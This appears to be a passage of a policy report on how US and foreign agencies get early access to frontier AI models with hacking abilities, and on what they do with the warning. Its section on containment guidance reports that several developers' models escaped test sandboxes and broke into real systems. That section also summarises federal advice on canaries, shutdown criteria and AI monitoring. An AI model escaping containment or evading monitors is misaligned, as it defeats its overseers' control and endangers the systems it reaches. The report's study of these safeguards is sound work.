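Strict confidentiality can also defeat the purpose of testing. Suppose the hospital company's terms forbid the agency to disclose anything it learns from the model. If the agency then discovers that the model can also break into a second records program, it may not be allowed to warn the hospitals that use that program. In its original notification, the company asked only that the attack code go no further than the software's maker and CISA, so officials could still tell hospitals that an attack existed. An agency would do well to negotiate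 a similar exception for warnings before testing starts, when neither side knows what the tests will find.

### The framework of August 2026

Under Section 3, the agencies had to turn these steps into a working framework by 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The White House did not release the document or the test metrics and gave no start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

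The document may not have been final. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to go over what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the current draft. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this decision baffling and objected to regulating such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules.

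Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Campus Technology, relying partly on Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed an earlier draft and sent the White House joint comments. They wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of people and compares the results. Some people might therefore use a version of a covered model before any agency had examined it, depending on how the framework defines a release.

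The framework also reportedly applies only to closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers. It leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. This makes some sense, since an agency can test an open model without asking permission, but it can do so only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. If tests show that a closed model is too dangerous, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards even after release, whereas the only time to act on a bad result for an open model is before release. The reported exclusion would give up that opportunity. Closed models may so far be better at hacking, in which case the exclusion will matter more as open models catch up.

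Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the government could explain who decides and how to appeal without revealing test questions. But the deadline passed, and CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished a week later.

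Companies had already been sharing models with the government without the framework. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 moved from a limited preview to wide availability on 9 July. Existing agreements and direct contact with officials seem to have been enough to arrange this. A framework would mainly add consistency, and outsiders cannot judge whether this one has done so while its text is secret.

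### Where access breaks down

An agency can have all the permissions it needs and still test badly. CAISI's most visible difficulty has been keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and forced him out four days later. According to SecureWorld, White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News that also mentions other departures.

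Any testing body would face the problem raised by the Burns affair, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. An agency that hires them has to manage conflicts of interest (Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job), but excluding them leaves far fewer qualified candidates. CAISI also lacks a permanent basis in law, which is unlikely to help it recruit.

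CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year has to cover five developers, which leaves at most $2 million per developer even if it spends nothing on its other work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The order gave several agencies more duties without new funding, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would provide the resources and technical work for the benchmark.

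Computing power can also limit testing. Suppose the agency in the hospital case wants ten attempts at each of its 20 break-ins, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Testing copies with and without safeguards brings the total to 400 runs. If each run takes six hours and the agency can run ten at a time, the testing takes ten days nonstop. That leaves four days out of two weeks to set up the tests, read the transcripts and write to the company.

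More machines would help, but it matters who owns them. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the agency's tests and train its next model to pass them. The agency can keep its tests secret by running them on its own classified machines, but then it has to buy the hardware and persuade the developer to hand over a copy of the model.

Secrecy then makes the results harder to use. The agency may find that a model can carry out an attack that the government has kept secret. It can tell the company that there is a problem, but perhaps not what the problem is, which makes it hard for engineers to fix. Customers learn even less. Campus Technology notes that buyers will not know which tests a model went through, what counted as a pass, or how one model compares with another.

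CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It stopped, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why, according to the Associated Press. The reason is not public. The centre did help write the ten practices for incidents that the government published in October, but those are general advice and contain no results for any named model.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. A manufacturer that advertises a good result knows that buyers can look it up. But when an AI developer announces that the government has tested its model, the public learns very little, because the developer could truthfully say the same about a model that did badly. This is a serious loss for an agency without blocking authority, because publishing a bad result, or being able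 to, is one of its few ways to put pressure on a developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the position in December 2026

The administration's main addition since the summer is the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy but does not test models. Jay Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. It first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a sympathetic account from a conservative site, reports that the force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

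The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord's self-policing with the June order, under which the government was to scrutinise models before release. It concludes that the White House apparently took the opposite approach with the Accord. The Accord did not repeal the order, so the two can coexist. But none of the steps that the Force and the signatories scheduled on 3 December, as CNA reported them, gives an agency access to a model.

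Some members of the Force seem to want more than that. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, said in October that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the Force was considering how officials could verify safety claims independently. Kupor suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards, while the government kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. An auditor's report would at least come from someone other than the developer. But if the company hires the auditor and the agency sees only the report, the agency is still being briefed rather than testing the model itself.

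According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would cover events that have already happened, and would not by itself oblige a company to give the government access to a model before release. The Force has 120 days to report to the president. If that period began with the announcement on 4 October, its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the companies' board committees to hold their first reviews.

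## What agencies do with early warning

After an agency learns that a model can break into hospital software, someone still has to find the flaw, write a patch and install it to protect hospitals. An agency such as CISA can do little of that work itself, but it can warn people, rank flaws by urgency and give orders to other parts of the government. It could do most of this after reading the company's public announcement, so early notification helps only if the agency uses the extra time.

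The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 for just over 40 chosen organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser in tests, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anthropic never planned a general release of this version. Logan Graham, who leads its frontier red team, expected other companies to release models of similar ability in six to 18 months, which would give defenders roughly that long to prepare.

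### Who heard about Mythos and who could use it

According to heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities, offensive and defensive, before any external release. On launch day, a company official told Axios that the briefings had included CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors". The official would not say whether Anthropic had briefed the Pentagon, which was trying to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk".

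Neither statement gives a date for the first briefing, so it is unclear how much warning officials had. CISA and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Axios, so the launch-day account came only from the company.

CISA received the briefing, but Axios' *Scoop* of 21 April, which relied on two unnamed sources, reported that it had no access to Mythos although several other agencies did. Axios' earlier *Scoop* on the NSA had revealed that the NSA was using the model, even though it belongs to the department that was trying to blacklist the model's developer.

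| Body | Did Anthropic say it had briefed it? | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Yes | None on 21 April; full access from about the second week of June |
| Commerce Department | Yes | CAISI was reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| NSA | The company would not discuss the Pentagon | In use by 21 April, for unknown purposes |
| Treasury | Not named | Still negotiating on 21 April |

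The June entry comes from Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), which also cites two unnamed people. One of them, a US official, said the Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. CISA had by then waited about two months for access.

It is unclear why CISA had to wait. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil within the agency was to blame. The White House was trying to widen access, though, and by mid-April it was discussing federal use of the model with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

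### Warnings to banks, states and Congress

Banks got the quickest warning. On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of the most important US banks to an urgent meeting and told them to take the model seriously, according to heise. About a week earlier, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had discussed AI security by phone with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies.

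The timing suggests that the briefings mattered here. Officials could hardly have read Anthropic's announcement, understood it and assembled the heads of the largest banks within a few hours. Without advance notice, the meeting would probably still have happened, but some days later.

It is less clear that the meeting changed what the banks did. According to heise, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the government had asked banks with access to Mythos to use it to search for vulnerabilities. But most organisations with access were already using it to look for flaws in their own networks, and JPMorgan Chase was a named partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for that purpose. Banks without access would have gained more from the warning, although they could not use Mythos to search for flaws.

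Operators of water systems and power grids normally look to CISA for such warnings. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined early White House calls with technology and security leaders but had little influence on the process, according to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Another source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was working on AI guidelines with its members, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

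An agency can issue a warning and security advice without a private briefing. On 28 April, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center published a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), whose listed sources are Anthropic's own publication, press reports and security firms' work. The centre told public bodies to turn on multi-factor authentication, replace default passwords, patch critical flaws faster and improve their software inventories.

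This is good advice, but it would also have been good in 2020. The centre could not tell a county hospital which of its programs Mythos could break into, because that information was not public. A confidential notification could include it, which seems to be the main advantage of early warning over a press release. It is also the information that a developer would be most reluctant to let an agency pass on.

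OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions that spring, according to the Turkish news site Anews, relaying a report by Axios. An aide called the sessions "proactive engagement", which doesn't show what the staff did with the information. The strongest reaction in the Anews article came after a different briefing, where members of Congress saw how jailbroken models (models altered to get around their safeguards) could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it very scary and said that such models needed guardrails. Seeing a model do something dangerous may be more persuasive than hearing its developer describe it.

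### Tests on classified systems

US intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on the government's secret networks. A US official told AP in June that the agencies had worked with Anthropic through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The two statements describe different achievements. A tester can find a vulnerability without using it to break in, and a classified network may have further barriers, such as having no internet connection.

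The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more limited and because the official was discussing the tests themselves, while Warner was relaying what he had heard. But the official was anonymous and the NSA declined to comment, so neither version is publicly confirmed. The official also did not say how many flaws the agencies found or whether anyone had fixed them.

The agencies needed access to the model, not just a briefing, to achieve these results. They might have achieved similar results with another model. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. They had a reason to play down any difference between Mythos and other models, because they were arguing against the June restrictions on Anthropic's newer models, but many said they regularly used other models for security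 audits.

### The directive and the clearinghouse

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 covers the defence of computer systems, not access to models. The Federal Register text gives agencies 30 days for most of its tasks. Besides the directives for civilian systems and the clearinghouse, agencies had to strengthen military and national security systems and look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA itself probably did not have Mythos on the day President Trump signed the order.

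CISA's directive came within eight days. On 10 June the agency issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws first. According to CISA (2026), the ranking depends on four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
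- how much control a successful attack gives them.

Agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, as Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, explained in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. They can leave many other flaws until the next system update.

The directive is a documented action with legal force, but the Mythos briefing probably had little influence on it. Butera described more than a decade of work behind the directive, which builds on earlier ones from 2019 and 2022. CISA also got access to Mythos at about the time it published the directive, too late to base the rules on its own tests. CISA cited AI as a reason for urgency, but the news had already covered that.

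Even a three-day deadline for patching can be slow. In October 2026 researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that up to 70% of websites use. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. The patch came out on 21 October, but the three days began only when CISA listed the flaws on 26 October. An agency could therefore wait until 29 October, eight days after the patch came out, and still comply.

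The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline. One of its aims is to keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws. Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, a platform that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August, CISA and the Treasury added a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before a case goes into VINCE (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

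In the hospital case, three security firms might each discover the same flaw in the patient-record software and report it. Gold Eagle would merge the reports into one case, confirm the flaw and give it a priority. Engineers from industry and government would then help the software's maker with the repair, and the clearinghouse would coordinate distribution of the patch. The programme coordinates repairs but does not order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026), so the maker could still decline to write the patch.

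The White House (2026) claimed that Gold Eagle would receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before" and had already begun receiving reports. It did not publish the number of flaws received or patches delivered. The National CIO Review reported in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* that the White House declined to name the participating companies, though officials confirmed that Mythos would be among the models searching for flaws. A month after the launch, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to fix first.

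Information sharing also had a legal weakness. Companies rely on liability protections in a 2015 law when they share information about flaws, and could stop sharing if they feared a lawsuit. Congress had extended the protections only until 30 September 2026, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned participants that the protections might be temporary.

Much of this work would have gone on without Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, had already set up a programme called Akrites to help open-source developers handle vulnerabilities. Chainguard, a security company, had started another, Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. The government can plausibly add an overview of these private schemes, which might otherwise scan the same software. That would be useful, but it depends far more on many companies reporting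 flaws over many months than on a developer briefing officials before one launch.

### What 30 days' notice is worth

Most of these measures depend on someone fixing the flaws, which takes time. In a hypothetical example, a developer tells an agency 30 days before release that its model can exploit 2,000 known flaws in software used by hospitals. Together, the software's makers and the hospitals' technicians can fix 30 flaws a day. By release day they have fixed 900, and 1,100 remain.

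| Repairs per day | Days of notice | Repaired by release | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 30 | 450 | 1,550 |
| 15 | 60 | 900 | 1,100 |

The value of notice depends on repair capacity. If budget cuts halve the repair rate to 15 a day, 1,550 flaws stay open, and the developer would have to give twice as much notice to reduce that to 1,100. The repairers would need to fix 67 a day to finish in 30 days.

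The table assumes that nobody finds new flaws in the meantime, which is unrealistic when defenders have an AI model that is very good at finding them. If they discover 40 more a day and repair 30, they will have 2,300 open flaws after a month, more than they started with. They may still be better off, because an attacker with a similar model might have found the same flaws first.

Ranking the flaws by urgency helps far more than a few extra days of warning. CISA found that only 1% of federal agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA. If the same shares applied to the hypothetical hospitals, 20 of the 2,000 flaws would be urgent, and even the slower team could repair those in two days. If it repaired them first, the 1,550 flaws left open would all be less urgent.

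This works only if the ranking is right, and a new model can make it wrong. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official responsible for vulnerability management, said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw in common software into one that let an attacker run commands remotely. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* also quotes him as saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". Even if most can be ignored, an agency has to know which flaws the newest models have made more serious, and with access to those models it can check this itself.

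Repairs often take longer in practice than in the invented example. According to Verizon figures cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 43 days, up from 32, and organisations had fully patched only 26% of these flaws. A 30-day warning would run out before the median repair was complete. GitLab sells tools for fixing software and benefits if the problem looks urgent, but the figures are Verizon's.

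Some equipment takes even longer to update. A specialist in such systems told Axios that updating a control device on a cargo ship or a mobile phone mast is harder than updating a laptop. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and many of them say that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to the organisations using Mythos and $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits mostly help to find flaws, although the model can presumably help write some patches too.

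Defenders also cannot be sure how long they have. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to give defenders time to work before attackers had anything comparable, but by 22 April Reuters had reported that unauthorised users had gained access through a vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access. An agency planning repairs around Graham's estimate of six to 18 months would have learned that at least a few outsiders had used the model within weeks.

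By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and President Trump's proposed budget for the next year would cut up to $707 million and another 766 jobs from the agency, according to Axios. CISA had no permanent director and had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. Andersen told Congress in April that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like".

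These cuts affect the work around software repairs. They do not halve the repair rate, as in the invented example, because CISA does not repair other organisations' software. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom at the agency to share threat intelligence with. A developer that wanted to warn CISA about a model would have the same difficulty. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said CISA lacked the "bench strength" to advise on how threats were changing. Some experts doubted how well it had protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so more money might not fix everything.

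CISA showed signs of a partial recovery. Andersen told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, fewer than half the number of jobs the budget proposal would remove. On 26 October CISA published a four-year strategy and gave itself 180 days to produce an implementation plan, a deadline about a year after the Mythos launch. Its political standing has not obviously improved. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the Super Intelligence Force when President Trump announced it.

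### Guidance on containing models under test

Agencies can also use what they learn to advise developers. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices addressing AI agents that escape their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that summer that their models had escaped and broken into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

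The agencies recommend that developers build single-use test environments and give an agent only the access it needs for its task. They also suggest placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches something it should not. They advise developers to decide in advance when to shut a test down, and to confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting it. They also advise against relying solely on other AI systems to watch the one under test, though Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring.

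The guidance would probably have appeared without any confidential notification. The White House called for work on AI incident response in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The companies' public disclosures then gave the agencies plenty of examples. But NIST also drew on its own centre's experience of testing frontier models securely, which it had partly because developers had voluntarily provided the models.

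*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, criticises the agencies for writing mainly for organisations that train and test agents rather than those the agents break into. A hospital would need to know how to recognise an intruding agent and what records to keep. CISA already advises such organisations, so it would be well placed to write a companion guide for them.

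### A warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA published a joint statement that they could hardly have made without a disclosure from developers. US companies had told the government about discoveries, connected with their latest models, that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but called for faster upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

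Without the companies' disclosures, the agencies would have had nothing to assess unless the NSA had found the same weaknesses itself. In June, the government had ordered a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, so the new findings made work already under way more urgent.

The agencies did not name the affected systems. Naming them could have helped attackers, but without the names, a bank is in much the same position as the county hospital that read California's bulletin. The bank knows it should upgrade its encryption soon, but the statement gives it no deadline or technical requirements, and no way to tell which systems to upgrade first.

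## Agencies outside the developer's home country

The US government also passed the cryptography findings to Britain, through classified channels between the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American partner, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

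The same day, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised companies and public bodies to switch promptly to quantum-resistant encryption. Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman said the EU shared the American concerns. It is unclear whether the BSI or the Commission knew more than the US agencies had published.

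Agencies abroad have even less leverage than CISA or CAISI. Suppose 200 German hospitals also use the patient-record program from the hospital case, and the company notifies CISA on 10 May. Germany's BSI can't order the company to wait, and it has no influence over American export rules. Unless the company or CISA chooses to tell it sooner, the BSI finds out on 1 June.

### Who was told what in 2026

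| Date | Body | Model | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 April | BSI, Germany | Mythos Preview | A briefing |
| April | Ireland's NCSC | Mythos Preview | The public announcement |
| By 21 April | UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Test access |
| From about 22 April | Officials in the Five Eyes countries | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Briefings, reportedly |
| By 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 | Test access |

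Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Four days later, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said her agency had not been able to test the model but had learned from personal discussions with the developers how it worked (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). She did not say whether those discussions began before the launch. She expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with software flaws, and said this raised questions of national and European sovereignty.

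Even a briefing was unusual in Europe. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Ireland's agency, also called the NCSC, said in its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* that it had reviewed the published technical material, but that the model was unavailable for independent testing. It still concluded that the capabilities Anthropic described appeared to be a significant change.

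Britain was better placed because UK AISI had tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. On 21 April the communications regulator Ofcom cited that evaluation to support its warning of a "clear escalation in capability" in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). An Irish regulator writing the same letter would have had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the model.

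Financial supervisors could also act without hearing from Anthropic, because they have authority over banks. European Central Bank supervisors planned to question bankers about the risks of Mythos, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). BaFin, the German financial regulator, told firms to prepare to fix newly discovered flaws quickly, but could not tell them which flaws to expect.

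### OpenAI's briefings and the Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI was briefing members of the alliance on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests for security work. Reuters, in a story carried by Newsmax (2026), said it could not independently verify the report and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

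The briefings came about a week after the launch, too late to influence it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) dates the launch to 14 April. The reported purpose of the briefings was to get the allied governments vetted and signed up to use the model. In the United States, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. The briefings were therefore partly a sales pitch, though a useful one if it helped an agency find flaws in its own systems.

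Two months later, on 22 June, the heads of the alliance's cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning, Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote. They asked business leaders to do five things:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be online
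- install patches faster
- deal with old software that no longer gets updates
- restrict and review who has access to critical systems
- rehearse their response to a breach.

There is no evidence that OpenAI's briefings led to this warning. The statement mentions no company, model or briefing, and CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement does not specifically cite secret sources. The agencies also had other information, since the NSA, whose cybersecurity director signed the statement, had been using Mythos since at least April, and UK AISI's evaluation was public. The briefings may have contributed, but the agencies could have written the same text without them.

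The statement also acknowledges that its recommended actions "are not new". Richard Horne, who heads the UK's NCSC and signed the statement, had called models like Mythos a "warning shot" that spring. But he did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", according to Clarke in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. If he is right, an agency abroad can give most of the necessary advice without private notice, as California's cybersecurity centre did in April.

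### How ENISA got access

ENISA supports the EU's member states on cybersecurity, while the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Neither had access to Mythos in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, which the company declined because of the short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

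IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. The Commission said that the AI Office's enforcement powers would start in August and that it would then secure access to Mythos if needed.

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). After the meeting, and eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, which would have made the agency the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

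The invitation did not give ENISA immediate access because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU and Anthropic were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Concern about that access is reasonable, since an agency that uses a foreign company's model to look for security flaws in its own networks may reveal those flaws to the company.

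On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models. On 1 July the European Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

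Even CISA had waited about two months for Mythos Preview, though it at least had a briefing before the launch.

It is unclear what ENISA will do with its access, or what would happen if its tests revealed a serious problem. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing.

### What decides who is told

Alliances matter a great deal, partly because an allied government can pass on information that the developer never sent abroad. The British NCSC heard about the cryptography discovery this way. But the NSA decides what to pass on, and the NCSC had to refer journalists to it for details. A country outside the alliance is less likely to receive even that much information.

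An existing testing agreement gives a foreign agency a direct working relationship with the developer, which may explain why UK AISI got early access to Mythos Preview. Such an agreement does not guarantee early access, however, and the institute later did not get it for Mythos 5.1.

Market size seems to matter less than one might expect. The EU is a far larger market than Britain, but it waited five months for something UK AISI had within two weeks. Negotiating for 27 countries probably helped the Commission get a meeting, as did the enforcement powers it was about to gain. A small country on its own could neither offer a developer a large market nor threaten it with a fine.

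The company's own choice may explain the biggest difference. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic. Unlike Mythos, Astra went on general sale, and the EU's new powers were already in force when it came out. OpenAI also did not have to deal with the June export order. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement on Mythos.

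Finally, the developer's home government can prevent access that the company has already offered. The June order, the clearest case, concerned use of the models, so it presumably left Anthropic free to describe them to foreign officials. The company may still prefer to tell its own government first. In November, Anthropic shared drafts of its separate research on post-quantum encryption with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Otto mentions no other government among the recipients.

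### How widely should a developer notify?

The main argument for notifying agencies in other countries is that countries use the same software. An attacker with a model like Mythos can attack a hospital in Munich as easily as one in Boston. If American hospitals hear about a flaw in May and German hospitals hear three weeks later, the German hospitals have less time to prepare.

Foreign agencies may also know about risks that nobody in the developer's country would think to check. Suppose most Bavarian laboratories send blood results to hospitals through a program that no American hospital uses. Neither the company nor CISA would test the model on that program. The BSI might do so on the first day, but only if it has access to the model. Without access, it would at least learn from a briefing that the program needs checking.

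In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, says that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", and calls for measures to prevent its misuse. A bank that can search its own systems with Mythos does have an advantage over one that can't. But his argument is about access for institutions such as banks, and briefing their regulator would not remove that advantage.

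The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complains that ENISA spent weeks asking an American company for a place in Project Glasswing, and that Washington could then stop new admissions overnight. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself. The office could then evaluate open models on its own, but it would still need the developer's cooperation for closed ones. On 1 December, several European ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

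The main argument against notifying more agencies is that the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each agency independently had a 2% chance of leaking a notification before release, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five agencies and 45% with 30. The real percentages are unknown. In November, 12 days after Anthropic had shared its drafts, The Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back important cryptography findings. There is no evidence that a recipient was responsible, and the companies' own staff also knew about the work.

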